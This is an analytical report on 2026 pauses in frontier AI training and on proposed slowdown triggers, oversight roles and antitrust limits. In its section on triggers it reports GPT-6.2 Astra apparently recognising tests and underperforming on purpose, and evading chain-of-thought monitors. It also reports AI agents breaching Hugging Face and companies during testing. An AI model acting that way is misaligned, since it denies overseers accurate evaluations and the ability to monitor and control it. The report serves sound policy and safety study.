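Astra stayed first on Epoch AI's index until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, more than five weeks after OpenAI resumed training. Astra's lead lasted about nine weeks, compared with a median of seven for earlier leaders.

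Even a real loss from so short a pause would be hard to detect. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, 11 days of progress adds about 0.4 points to the index, far less than the margin of error for a single model.

OpenAI's revenue shows no obvious damage either. It was running at more than $40 billion a year in mid-August, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026), and OpenAI later told investors that the figure was $50 billion and rising quickly. But customers pay for released models, so these figures are little evidence of how a pause in training affected the company, and revenue might have grown faster without the pause.

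Meanwhile, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Google released four Gemini 4 models, starting with Argon in October. OpenAI had no new flagship to compete with Argon because it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Depending on when in October it would have released that model, OpenAI went two and a half to seven weeks without a new flagship before GPT-6.2 Astra arrived. If a developer earns back much of its training cost in the few months after release, that gap was a substantial loss. The withheld release therefore probably cost OpenAI more than the pause itself, though both could have contributed to the gap.

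#### Direct costs and the stock market

OpenAI also said that the summer's security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face breach cost between $4 million and $15 million. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $15 million in less than three hours.

The new monitoring is a more lasting burden. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers, though this varies widely by type of work. A rival that monitors less can use that compute for research.

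Anthropic has described its own delays as costly, but nobody has published figures that isolate the expense. It released Fable 5.1 within days of disclosing its summer pause in RL. Its revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, and the spring's frozen training tasks and reassigned engineers could have contributed to that, as could the suspension of Fable 5.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day the pretraining delay was announced, adding nearly $200 billion to its market value. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, linked the rise to the news. One day's trading can't show why investors bought. They may have thought better security was worth a six-week delay, or they may have been reacting to something else. Still, the rise weakens the idea that a listed company must expect its share price to fall whenever it announces a delay.

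### Scarce compute, savings and publicity

Siegler's cynics suspected that the companies had other reasons for slowing. Those suspicions fit some cases much better than others.

A compute shortage is a poor explanation for OpenAI's pauses. The summer and September pauses both followed documented failures, and an outside victim had already reported the first failure. OpenAI then used extra compute for monitoring and for attacks on its own defences. A company short of chips would be unlikely to fix the shortage in 11 days.

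A shortage of compute is harder to rule out as a cause of Anthropic's pretraining delay, because no incident explains the timing. Anthropic's monthly payments to SpaceXAI are due to begin in December, so it may have more capacity for a large training run in January than it had in November. It is also still moving sensitive work to its new restricted clusters. Waiting for secure capacity would be a safety measure, but it would also suit the company's supply of chips.

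Saving money is a less plausible motive for the pauses. Anthropic had ample cash and owed much of its compute bill whether or not it trained models. Using the idle chips to serve customers could have reduced the cost of the delay but wouldn't have made it profitable. OpenAI spent money on security work, which also makes this motive less likely, although outsiders can't check how much it spent.

Publicity probably influenced how the companies announced their pauses more than whether they paused. OpenAI announced the September pause within hours of disclosing the government-website incidents, but took three weeks to announce that it had ended. From 1 to 23 October, people outside the company could reasonably have believed that the pause was still in effect.

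Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its listing, when, as Nolan notes, it faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies. But it had already disclosed a delay in its filing of 26 October, so the reaction to the listing can't have been the original reason for delaying. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about speed as if someone else controlled it. The criticism of his rhetoric is fair, but OpenAI did stop training in September and did withhold a model.

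### What the companies were willing to give up

Frontier developers will stop important work for days or weeks when they find a serious failure in their own systems. OpenAI did so in September while it held first place on Epoch AI's index with rivals close behind, so competition had not made stopping impossible. OpenAI has said its August pause applied its promise to slow or stop when proceeding would pose an unacceptable risk.

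None of the known pauses in training required a company to stop selling its existing models, and most ended within about a month. The strongest evidence that a developer would accept a loss is OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, followed by its abandonment of the model that had reached the internet. Even these decisions fall far short of stopping for a year or letting a rival build a lead it might keep.

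The known cases may also give too favourable an impression, because a company that finds a problem and carries on has little reason to say so. Google disclosed only on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. KTVU's chronology of the year's incidents records that disclosure but no pause by Google. In August, Meta had disclosed a similar breach, also during testing by Irregular.

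### Why rivals' responses remain unknown

In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of the same kinds of training within weeks of each other. Anthropic responded quickly to OpenAI's disclosure, but it stopped its evaluations because it had found breaches of its own. Amodei (2026) later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Anthropic's own breaches make it impossible to tell whether it would have paused on that principle alone.

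The companies also gave rivals little chance to respond. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in RL after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own after most of the work had restarted. In September, competitors had at most six days between OpenAI's announcement and the restart. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can reward or punish a rival's choice only after it can observe that choice. If rivals learn about a pause only afterwards, it provides no test of whether they would have joined.

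Anthropic's pretraining delay is closer to a real test, because the company announced it before it was over and it should last at least six weeks. OpenAI responded the same day with a post that called for shared limits and referred to its own September pause. Constantin's account of the post doesn't mention a new pause.

All three companies released new models in the five weeks between Anthropic's stock-market filing and Amodei's essay, so releases are a poor guide to whether a company has slowed its next pretraining run. Outsiders would need the planned and actual start dates of each rival's next run to know whether it had waited.

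## What would trigger a slowdown and what it would limit

Most of the pauses of 2026 began after a company discovered that its models had done something wrong. A shared rule could take effect after such an event or on the basis of an earlier measurement. It would also have to specify which activity it limits. On 30 November 2026, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI each proposed limits tied to what models can do, but neither proposal specified the level of capability at which anyone would have to stop.

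| Trigger | What it measures | Who could measure it | Earliest warning | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Actual harm, or a model exceeding its limits | The developer, victims or investigators | After the first failure | A fault peculiar to one badly configured test | An intrusion that nobody notices |
| Dangerous-capability threshold | Performance on tests of, for example, hacking | The developer or outside testers | After some training, before release | Skill in tests that does not carry over to real targets | A model that does badly because it recognises the test |
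| Rate of progress | Gains in test scores over time | The developer or a research institute | Months after progress speeds up | One large jump mistaken for a trend | Gains in unreleased models |
| Missing or failed safety case | The strength of the evidence for safety | The developer, then reviewers | Before the next stage begins | A safe model whose developer cannot yet prove it | A persuasive argument based on faulty tests |
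| Amount of compute | Calculations used in training | The developer or its data-centre supplier | Before training begins | A large but inefficient training run | A dangerous model trained efficiently |

### Incidents and dangerous capabilities

Companies have acted on incidents more often than on any other trigger. Incidents are hard to dismiss, but they give no warning of the first failure. A rule based on them can also take effect only after someone reports one, and Google, for example, took about four months to disclose Gemini's break-ins. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to report serious incidents, according to Diario TI. A shared trigger would also need an agreed scale of severity, or each company would decide for itself which failures counted.

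Tests of dangerous capabilities can give earlier warning, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Early results led OpenAI to pause some work on the model in August, and in September OpenAI decided that it had crossed the Critical threshold for hacking. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, and had found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's browser. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI then restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users.

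The rating came before Astra's release and changed what OpenAI did, but its lasting effect was to limit access to the model, which still went on sale in a restricted form. The rating also came too late to help Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it in July ran on other models, none of which OpenAI had rated Critical.

A threshold also turns a gradual change into a yes-or-no answer. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level, and rated GPT-6.2 Sol below High. The tests included diagnosing failed research experiments and reducing the training time of a small language model. Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models scored almost the same on OpenAI's in-house version of the Epoch index, though they differed substantially on several other tests. OpenAI released both on the same day,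 because a High rating does not require a halt.

The tests may also be losing accuracy. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. On OpenAI's biology tests for the High level, it did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose. The two sets of tests may have covered different skills, but a regulator deciding whether to halt training would have had to choose which results to rely on.

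### Rates of progress

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year. Such a rule needs a measure of capability that still works as models improve, but most tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right.

METR's "time horizon" was designed to last longer. METR timed people on tasks ranging from one second to about eight hours, then estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, which was released in late 2025. The upper end of the uncertainty range was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. At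 an 80% success rate, the estimate fell to 27 minutes. Whether the model would have crossed a two-hour threshold therefore depends on the success rate a regulator chose.

In May 2026, METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A rule that stopped development at a 40-hour horizon, or when the horizon doubled too quickly, could not be applied until METR had longer tasks.

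Composite indexes last longer but give late and imprecise warnings. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled came out about a year after the change began. It was also too imprecise to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in its own policy, a twofold speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that an estimate published with Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

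Another approach is to measure how much research AI does by itself, which might show a speed-up before test scores do. A second report, *Research acceleration* (November 2026), gave OpenAI's figures. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI warned that part of that rise may reflect a change in the tasks researchers delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the success rate would be 52%. If they moved to three monitoring tasks for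 every coding task, it would rise to 65.5% without any improvement in the agents.

Anthropic's equivalent figure has a different weakness. Anthropic found that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development tasks in August, with people only supervising. Claude rated the tasks itself on an outside company's scale before people checked the results, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*.

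An increase in automated work may not speed up progress by the same proportion. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its own progress since August 2025 at 16.4 index points a year, compared with Epoch AI's 14 points for the industry since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, though the two versions of the index may not match exactly. A trigger set at a doubling of automated work would have gone off at OpenAI this autumn, even though the pace of progress had not doubled.

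### Safety cases and compute

A capability threshold stops work when tests reveal a danger, whereas a safety-case rule stops work until the developer has shown that continuing is safe, even if no test has found a danger. The safety-case rule gives earlier warning, but it would also stop harmless models whenever developers lacked the methods to prove them safe.

A safety case can still miss a danger if it relies on a method that no longer works. Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering or acting. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring. Mowshowitz acknowledges that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they had access to both the model's reasoning and its actions. A safety case written for one model may therefore be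 too weak for the next.

Compute is the easiest of the five to measure in advance, since a developer must reserve chips before starting a large training run. But developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip. If a regulator capped training compute at today's level and developers then doubled their efficiency, they could stay under the cap and still train a model that would previously have needed twice as much compute as the cap allows.

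A compute trigger could miss a speed-up like Anthropic's recent one, which METR found did not come from faster growth in training compute. Amodei prefers thresholds on capability to caps on compute. A regulator could still use a compute limit to decide which training runs to examine, without treating a run's size as proof of danger.

### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure on 22 November in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and set common limits based partly on it.

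A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a test text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

This equals the Nth root of 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N). If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

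OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training for this purpose. The conversions below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice, and give the typical probability as a geometric mean.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
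| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki bases his argument on the large effects of these small changes. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. He thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than it improves monitoring. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on a concrete achievement required before passing it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

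Perplexity has an advantage over most capability tests as a trigger because a developer can calculate it during pretraining, before teaching the model to use tools or discovering everything it can do. It also reflects efficiency gains that a count of chips would miss. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for that reason.

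#### What perplexity misses

Pachocki lists four difficulties himself. One is that developers use different training data and test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. They also divide text into tokens differently, which can change the score by itself. In the earlier example, the model divided the text into three tokens and gave the whole text a probability of 1/64, so its perplexity was the cube root of 64, or 4. If another company's model gave the same text the same probability but divided it into six tokens, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, or 2, even though both models predicted the text equally well.

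Developers could largely solve this by using one text and dividing by its length in characters. They would also have to keep the text out of everyone's training data, because a model that had memorised it would score well without being more capable. Outsiders can't currently check OpenAI's scores because the code behind them is private, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes.

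A second difficulty, more serious for a safety rule, is that perplexity does not capture gains made after pretraining, and longer reasoning can make a model much more capable without changing its score. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart, though they are almost three years apart. If regulators had set a limit just beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have developed GPT-5.2, with all its gains in reasoning, without reaching that limit.

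Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that its lowest possible value is unknown. Perplexity has a floor because some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. As scores approach that floor, smaller improvements represent larger jumps in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large ones.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief says companies' scores are not directly comparable. Perplexity could work as an early alarm that prompts closer testing, but a model that stays below the limit could still be dangerous.

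### OpenAI's limits relative to people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the statement that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, builds on Pachocki's essay. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. It also proposes that developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

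The first proposal covers a danger that most safety tests do not address. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. Under this proposal, a developer could pass every test for misuse and bad behaviour and still have to stop. The second proposal combines a threshold with a safety case, so a developer whose system reaches a certain ability must prove that it is safe.

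They recommend using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds. At the first threshold, they want safeguards to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. That condition could soon restrict OpenAI itself, given how GPT-6.2 Astra performed against chain-of-thought monitors.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and no accepted scale links that to human intelligence, so it cannot show how far a model exceeds people. Predicting OpenAI's code well also does not establish that a person could understand the model's plans. Both judgments would have to rest mostly on the "other evaluations", which the statement does not name.

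Constantin points out that OpenAI also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot". OpenAI's 2023 proposal was more specific about who would check compliance, calling for an international authority to inspect the most powerful projects. The new proposal describes a possible industry standard, but it is not yet a rule that could stop a training run.

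### Amodei's thresholds and waiting period

Amodei proposed two separate limits for a future law. The first would let a regulator block the training or deployment of a model that had passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Like OpenAI, he did not give values for the thresholds, and Diario TI reports that he would have a qualified agency set them. This limit could go further than OpenAI's rating of Astra did, because it could stop the training itself.

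Some of his critics want a permanent limit. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). With a ban, no one would have to decide when to resume, but someone would still need a way to recognise an uncontrollable model before a developer finished building it.

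The second limit is the waiting period. Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a range, from AI writing code that filters training data, which companies have allowed for years, to each model building its successor without human involvement or understanding. To keep companies away from that extreme, he would bar them for an initial 60 to 90 days from using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. An agency could make the wait much longer.

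Every sufficiently improved model would set off the waiting period, even without the evidence of danger that the other triggers require. The waiting period therefore works like a permanent speed limit, and it gives people time to examine each new model before it influences the next.

Amodei presents Anthropic's own 14-day wait as an experiment and "a first small step". He argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and he may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

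### How much time 14 or 90 days would add

A waiting period delays the next model by less than its full length, because researchers can carry on with the previous one. Suppose they work s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of w days, they complete only as much work as the new model would have let them do in w/s days. The wait therefore adds

w × (1 − 1/s) days,

as long as the successor is not finished before the wait ends. If s is 1.5, a 90-day wait allows 60 days' worth of progress and adds 30 days.

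| Speed with the new model, compared with the old | Time added by a 14-day wait | Time added by a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 18 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 30 days |
| Twice | 7 days | 45 days |
| No progress possible with the old model | 14 days | 90 days |

If a company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and can complete its successor in 120 days with the new model's help, the successor would be ready on 1 May without a wait. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the successor would be ready on about 6 May under Anthropic's rule and on 31 May under the 90-day rule. With a threefold speed-up, the 90-day rule would delay it by 60 days, to 30 June.

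The effect is greater when models follow one another quickly. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, The Indian Express reported. If a successor took 45 days with the new model's help, it would take 67.5 days with the old model alone. Under a 90-day wait, the company would finish the successor before it could use the new model for capability research, so development would take 22.5 days, or 50%, longer. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add about five days, or 10%.

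These examples assume that every model counts as a significant advance and that the wait affects only capability research. They also leave out the benefit of exempting safety work. Safety researchers could use the new model for 14 or 90 days while their colleagues used the old one, which would help safety research catch up even if the delay was short. The size of this benefit would depend on keeping the two kinds of research apart, but better tools for training or debugging often serve both.

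#### Häggström's objection

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait trivial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improving AI would become impossible to stop after six more generations. Six such waits would then delay that point by 84 days. He regards even this estimate as generous, because it assumes that six generations would be needed and that no progress would occur during the waits.

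His arithmetic fairly tests the case the waiting period is meant for, in which each model does nearly all the work on the next. The same calculation gives 360 days for a 60-day wait and 540 days for a 90-day wait. The length of the wait matters much more than the principle of having one, and Anthropic chose a length that would leave little time to discover a problem and repair it. In April, Anthropic took about a month just to rebuild the system that checked its training tasks.

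Amodei accepts that 14 days is much shorter than the wait he wants a law to require. Häggström objects more to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait until its competitors must do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do, and he would prefer it to stop altogether. In Gan's model, slowing down alone reduces the danger, but by far less than slowing down together. This supports both Häggström's view that a longer wait by Anthropic alone would achieve something and Amodei's view that it would not be enough.

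A 90-day law could also be weaker than it looks. A developer might improve its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, and never trigger the waiting period. It might also use a partly trained model for research before the waiting period began. To close the first gap, regulators would need a measure of capability that works across companies and counts gains from both reasoning and pretraining. Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's perplexity scores as a step towards a common measure, but in their current form they don't work across companies or count both kinds of gain.

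## Who in and around the companies could call for a slowdown

A trigger for a slowdown has no effect unless somebody acts on it. In Formula 1 the Race Director does so, and this person learns of the danger from the marshals, has no stake in who wins, and can slow every car. Anyone who might call for a slowdown in AI can likewise be judged by whether they know about the danger, whether they would gain or lose from a halt, and whether they can bind every competitor. Many people in and around the companies know about the danger, but none of them can bind every competitor, and American competition law makes it risky for the companies to solve that problem by agreeing among themselves.

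### The chief executives

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

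His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
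- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Three days later Zuckerberg implied that no general slowdown was necessary.

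Altman matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but none of the four named a speed, a date or a model they would delay. Berkowitz therefore overstated their promises in describing the day as one on which industry moguls "vowed to limit themselves". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season stunt. Anthropic has since postponed one pretraining run, which partly meets his challenge.

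Company leaders' motives are hard to infer from their positions in the race. Amodei called for a slowdown soon after OpenAI's Astra took first place on Epoch AI's index, which might suggest that he wanted time to catch up. But Altman, whose company had just taken the lead, agreed with him within hours.

Chief executives know more about their own models than any outsider does, though OpenAI's leaders missed the early signs of trouble in May. Each chief executive can stop only their own company. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down, or stop for a time, provided that its closest rivals verifiably did the same.

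### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to human survival, had already published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Musk, who announced his own AI company four months later. No laboratory paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

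Amodei argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because developers could have done little with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what goes wrong. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

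He has a good case about alignment research, but the 2023 letter also asked laboratories to write shared safety protocols and help policymakers build oversight systems. Neither task required studying a dangerous model. Three years later, the companies' own staff complained mainly about the lack of such systems.

### Employees

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warn that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

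Many of the most prominent signatories are executives. Amodei signed, as did Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Pachocki and Mark Chen, who run research at OpenAI. So did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Their seniority makes the statement stronger evidence of danger, since they know the systems well. It also makes the statement a poor measure of pressure from junior staff, because several signatories could have slowed their own teams. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, added that he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

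Some employees have gone further. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives" (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of alignment, stayed, but he put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

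Most employees who own shares would lose money from a long halt, which makes their warnings more credible. But employees can withhold only their own work, and a researcher who leaves one laboratory can be working at another within weeks.

### Boards and shareholders

Directors have the clearest legal power to stop a company. They can refuse to pay for a training run, forbid a release or dismiss the chief executive. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can also halt a model's release, even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI agreed to this with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025.

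Using such power is harder. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back and replace most of the directors who had removed him. Directors who ordered an unpopular halt could face the same revolt, although this board had not tried to stop a particular model. The episode also shows how much power employees have when they act together, though here they used it to restore their chief executive.

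Directors also owe duties to shareholders, which the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists among the legal risks of a joint slowdown. The risk is probably small for a board that slows its own company. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Courts also rarely overrule an honest and informed business decision, so directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, could probably delay a Gemini model for safety without losing a lawsuit.

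Shareholders can elect directors, sue them or sell their shares, but they cannot order a company to stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have bet so heavily on speed that they will not let the companies slow down. The evidence so far suggests investors are less of an obstacle. Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders, and its shares rose on the day it announced its delay, though investors have not yet had to react to a delay of a year.

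Large funds that own shares in many technology companies have less reason than any single developer to want a race. They lose little when one of their holdings overtakes another, and a catastrophe would damage all of them. In Gan's model, these two considerations push individual companies to go too fast. But a fund that pressed several developers to slow down together would take a legal risk. In 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming that the asset managers had used their holdings in rival coal companies to reduce the supply of coal.

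### Outside evaluators

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and reverse the decision, held by someone who has something to lose by failing to act. The evaluators now entering AI companies can detect problems and challenge decisions, but they cannot stop anything.

Amodei offers bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things his plan leaves out. The bank cannot stop paying them if it dislikes their findings. They can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, in a sequence everyone knows in advance. They can also act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

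As a remedy, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor inside each laboratory, paid from a pooled fund supported by all participating laboratories. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could halt training runs above a stated amount of compute, the release of models above a stated capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. A contract would be enough to start, but they think the arrangement would need a law to last. In October, as far as they could see, no laboratory had said who outside the company could order a halt.

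Their case rests partly on a survey of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to stock-exchange trading halts. Almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But a rule had to spread to appear in such a survey, so the fifty cases don't show how often such rules fail to spread. A supervisor may also leave its powers unused. In one of their examples, Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

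A contract with one laboratory would bind only that laboratory. If every developer gave the same supervisor the right to stop them all, a single decision could slow the whole field. Such an arrangement could also expose the companies to an antitrust claim.

### Why an agreement to slow may be illegal

*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that American specialists fear a collective AI slowdown could be an illegal arrangement between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

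The most detailed analysis is *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), by Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk. It examines a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones. Other developers receive a notice and pause similar work. They all resume once safety measures meet set thresholds. The legal risk depends on what makes the companies pause.

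| Version | Why the companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because they have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They have signed a contract with one another | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each has signed with the same auditor, whose finding against one company stops the others | Uncertain, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
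| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders them to | None for obeying it |

Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause effective would also prove in court that the companies had an agreement. This problem is harder to avoid in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a slowdown holds only if each company can quickly detect and respond to a rival's cheating. Even OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it could have become an agreement between two companies, because the rival would presumably have had to consent to the help.

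#### The defences

A company accused of illegally agreeing to slow down could deny that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself establish one. Executives who read one another's essays and then slow down for their own reasons may therefore avoid liability, but each remains free to speed up again.

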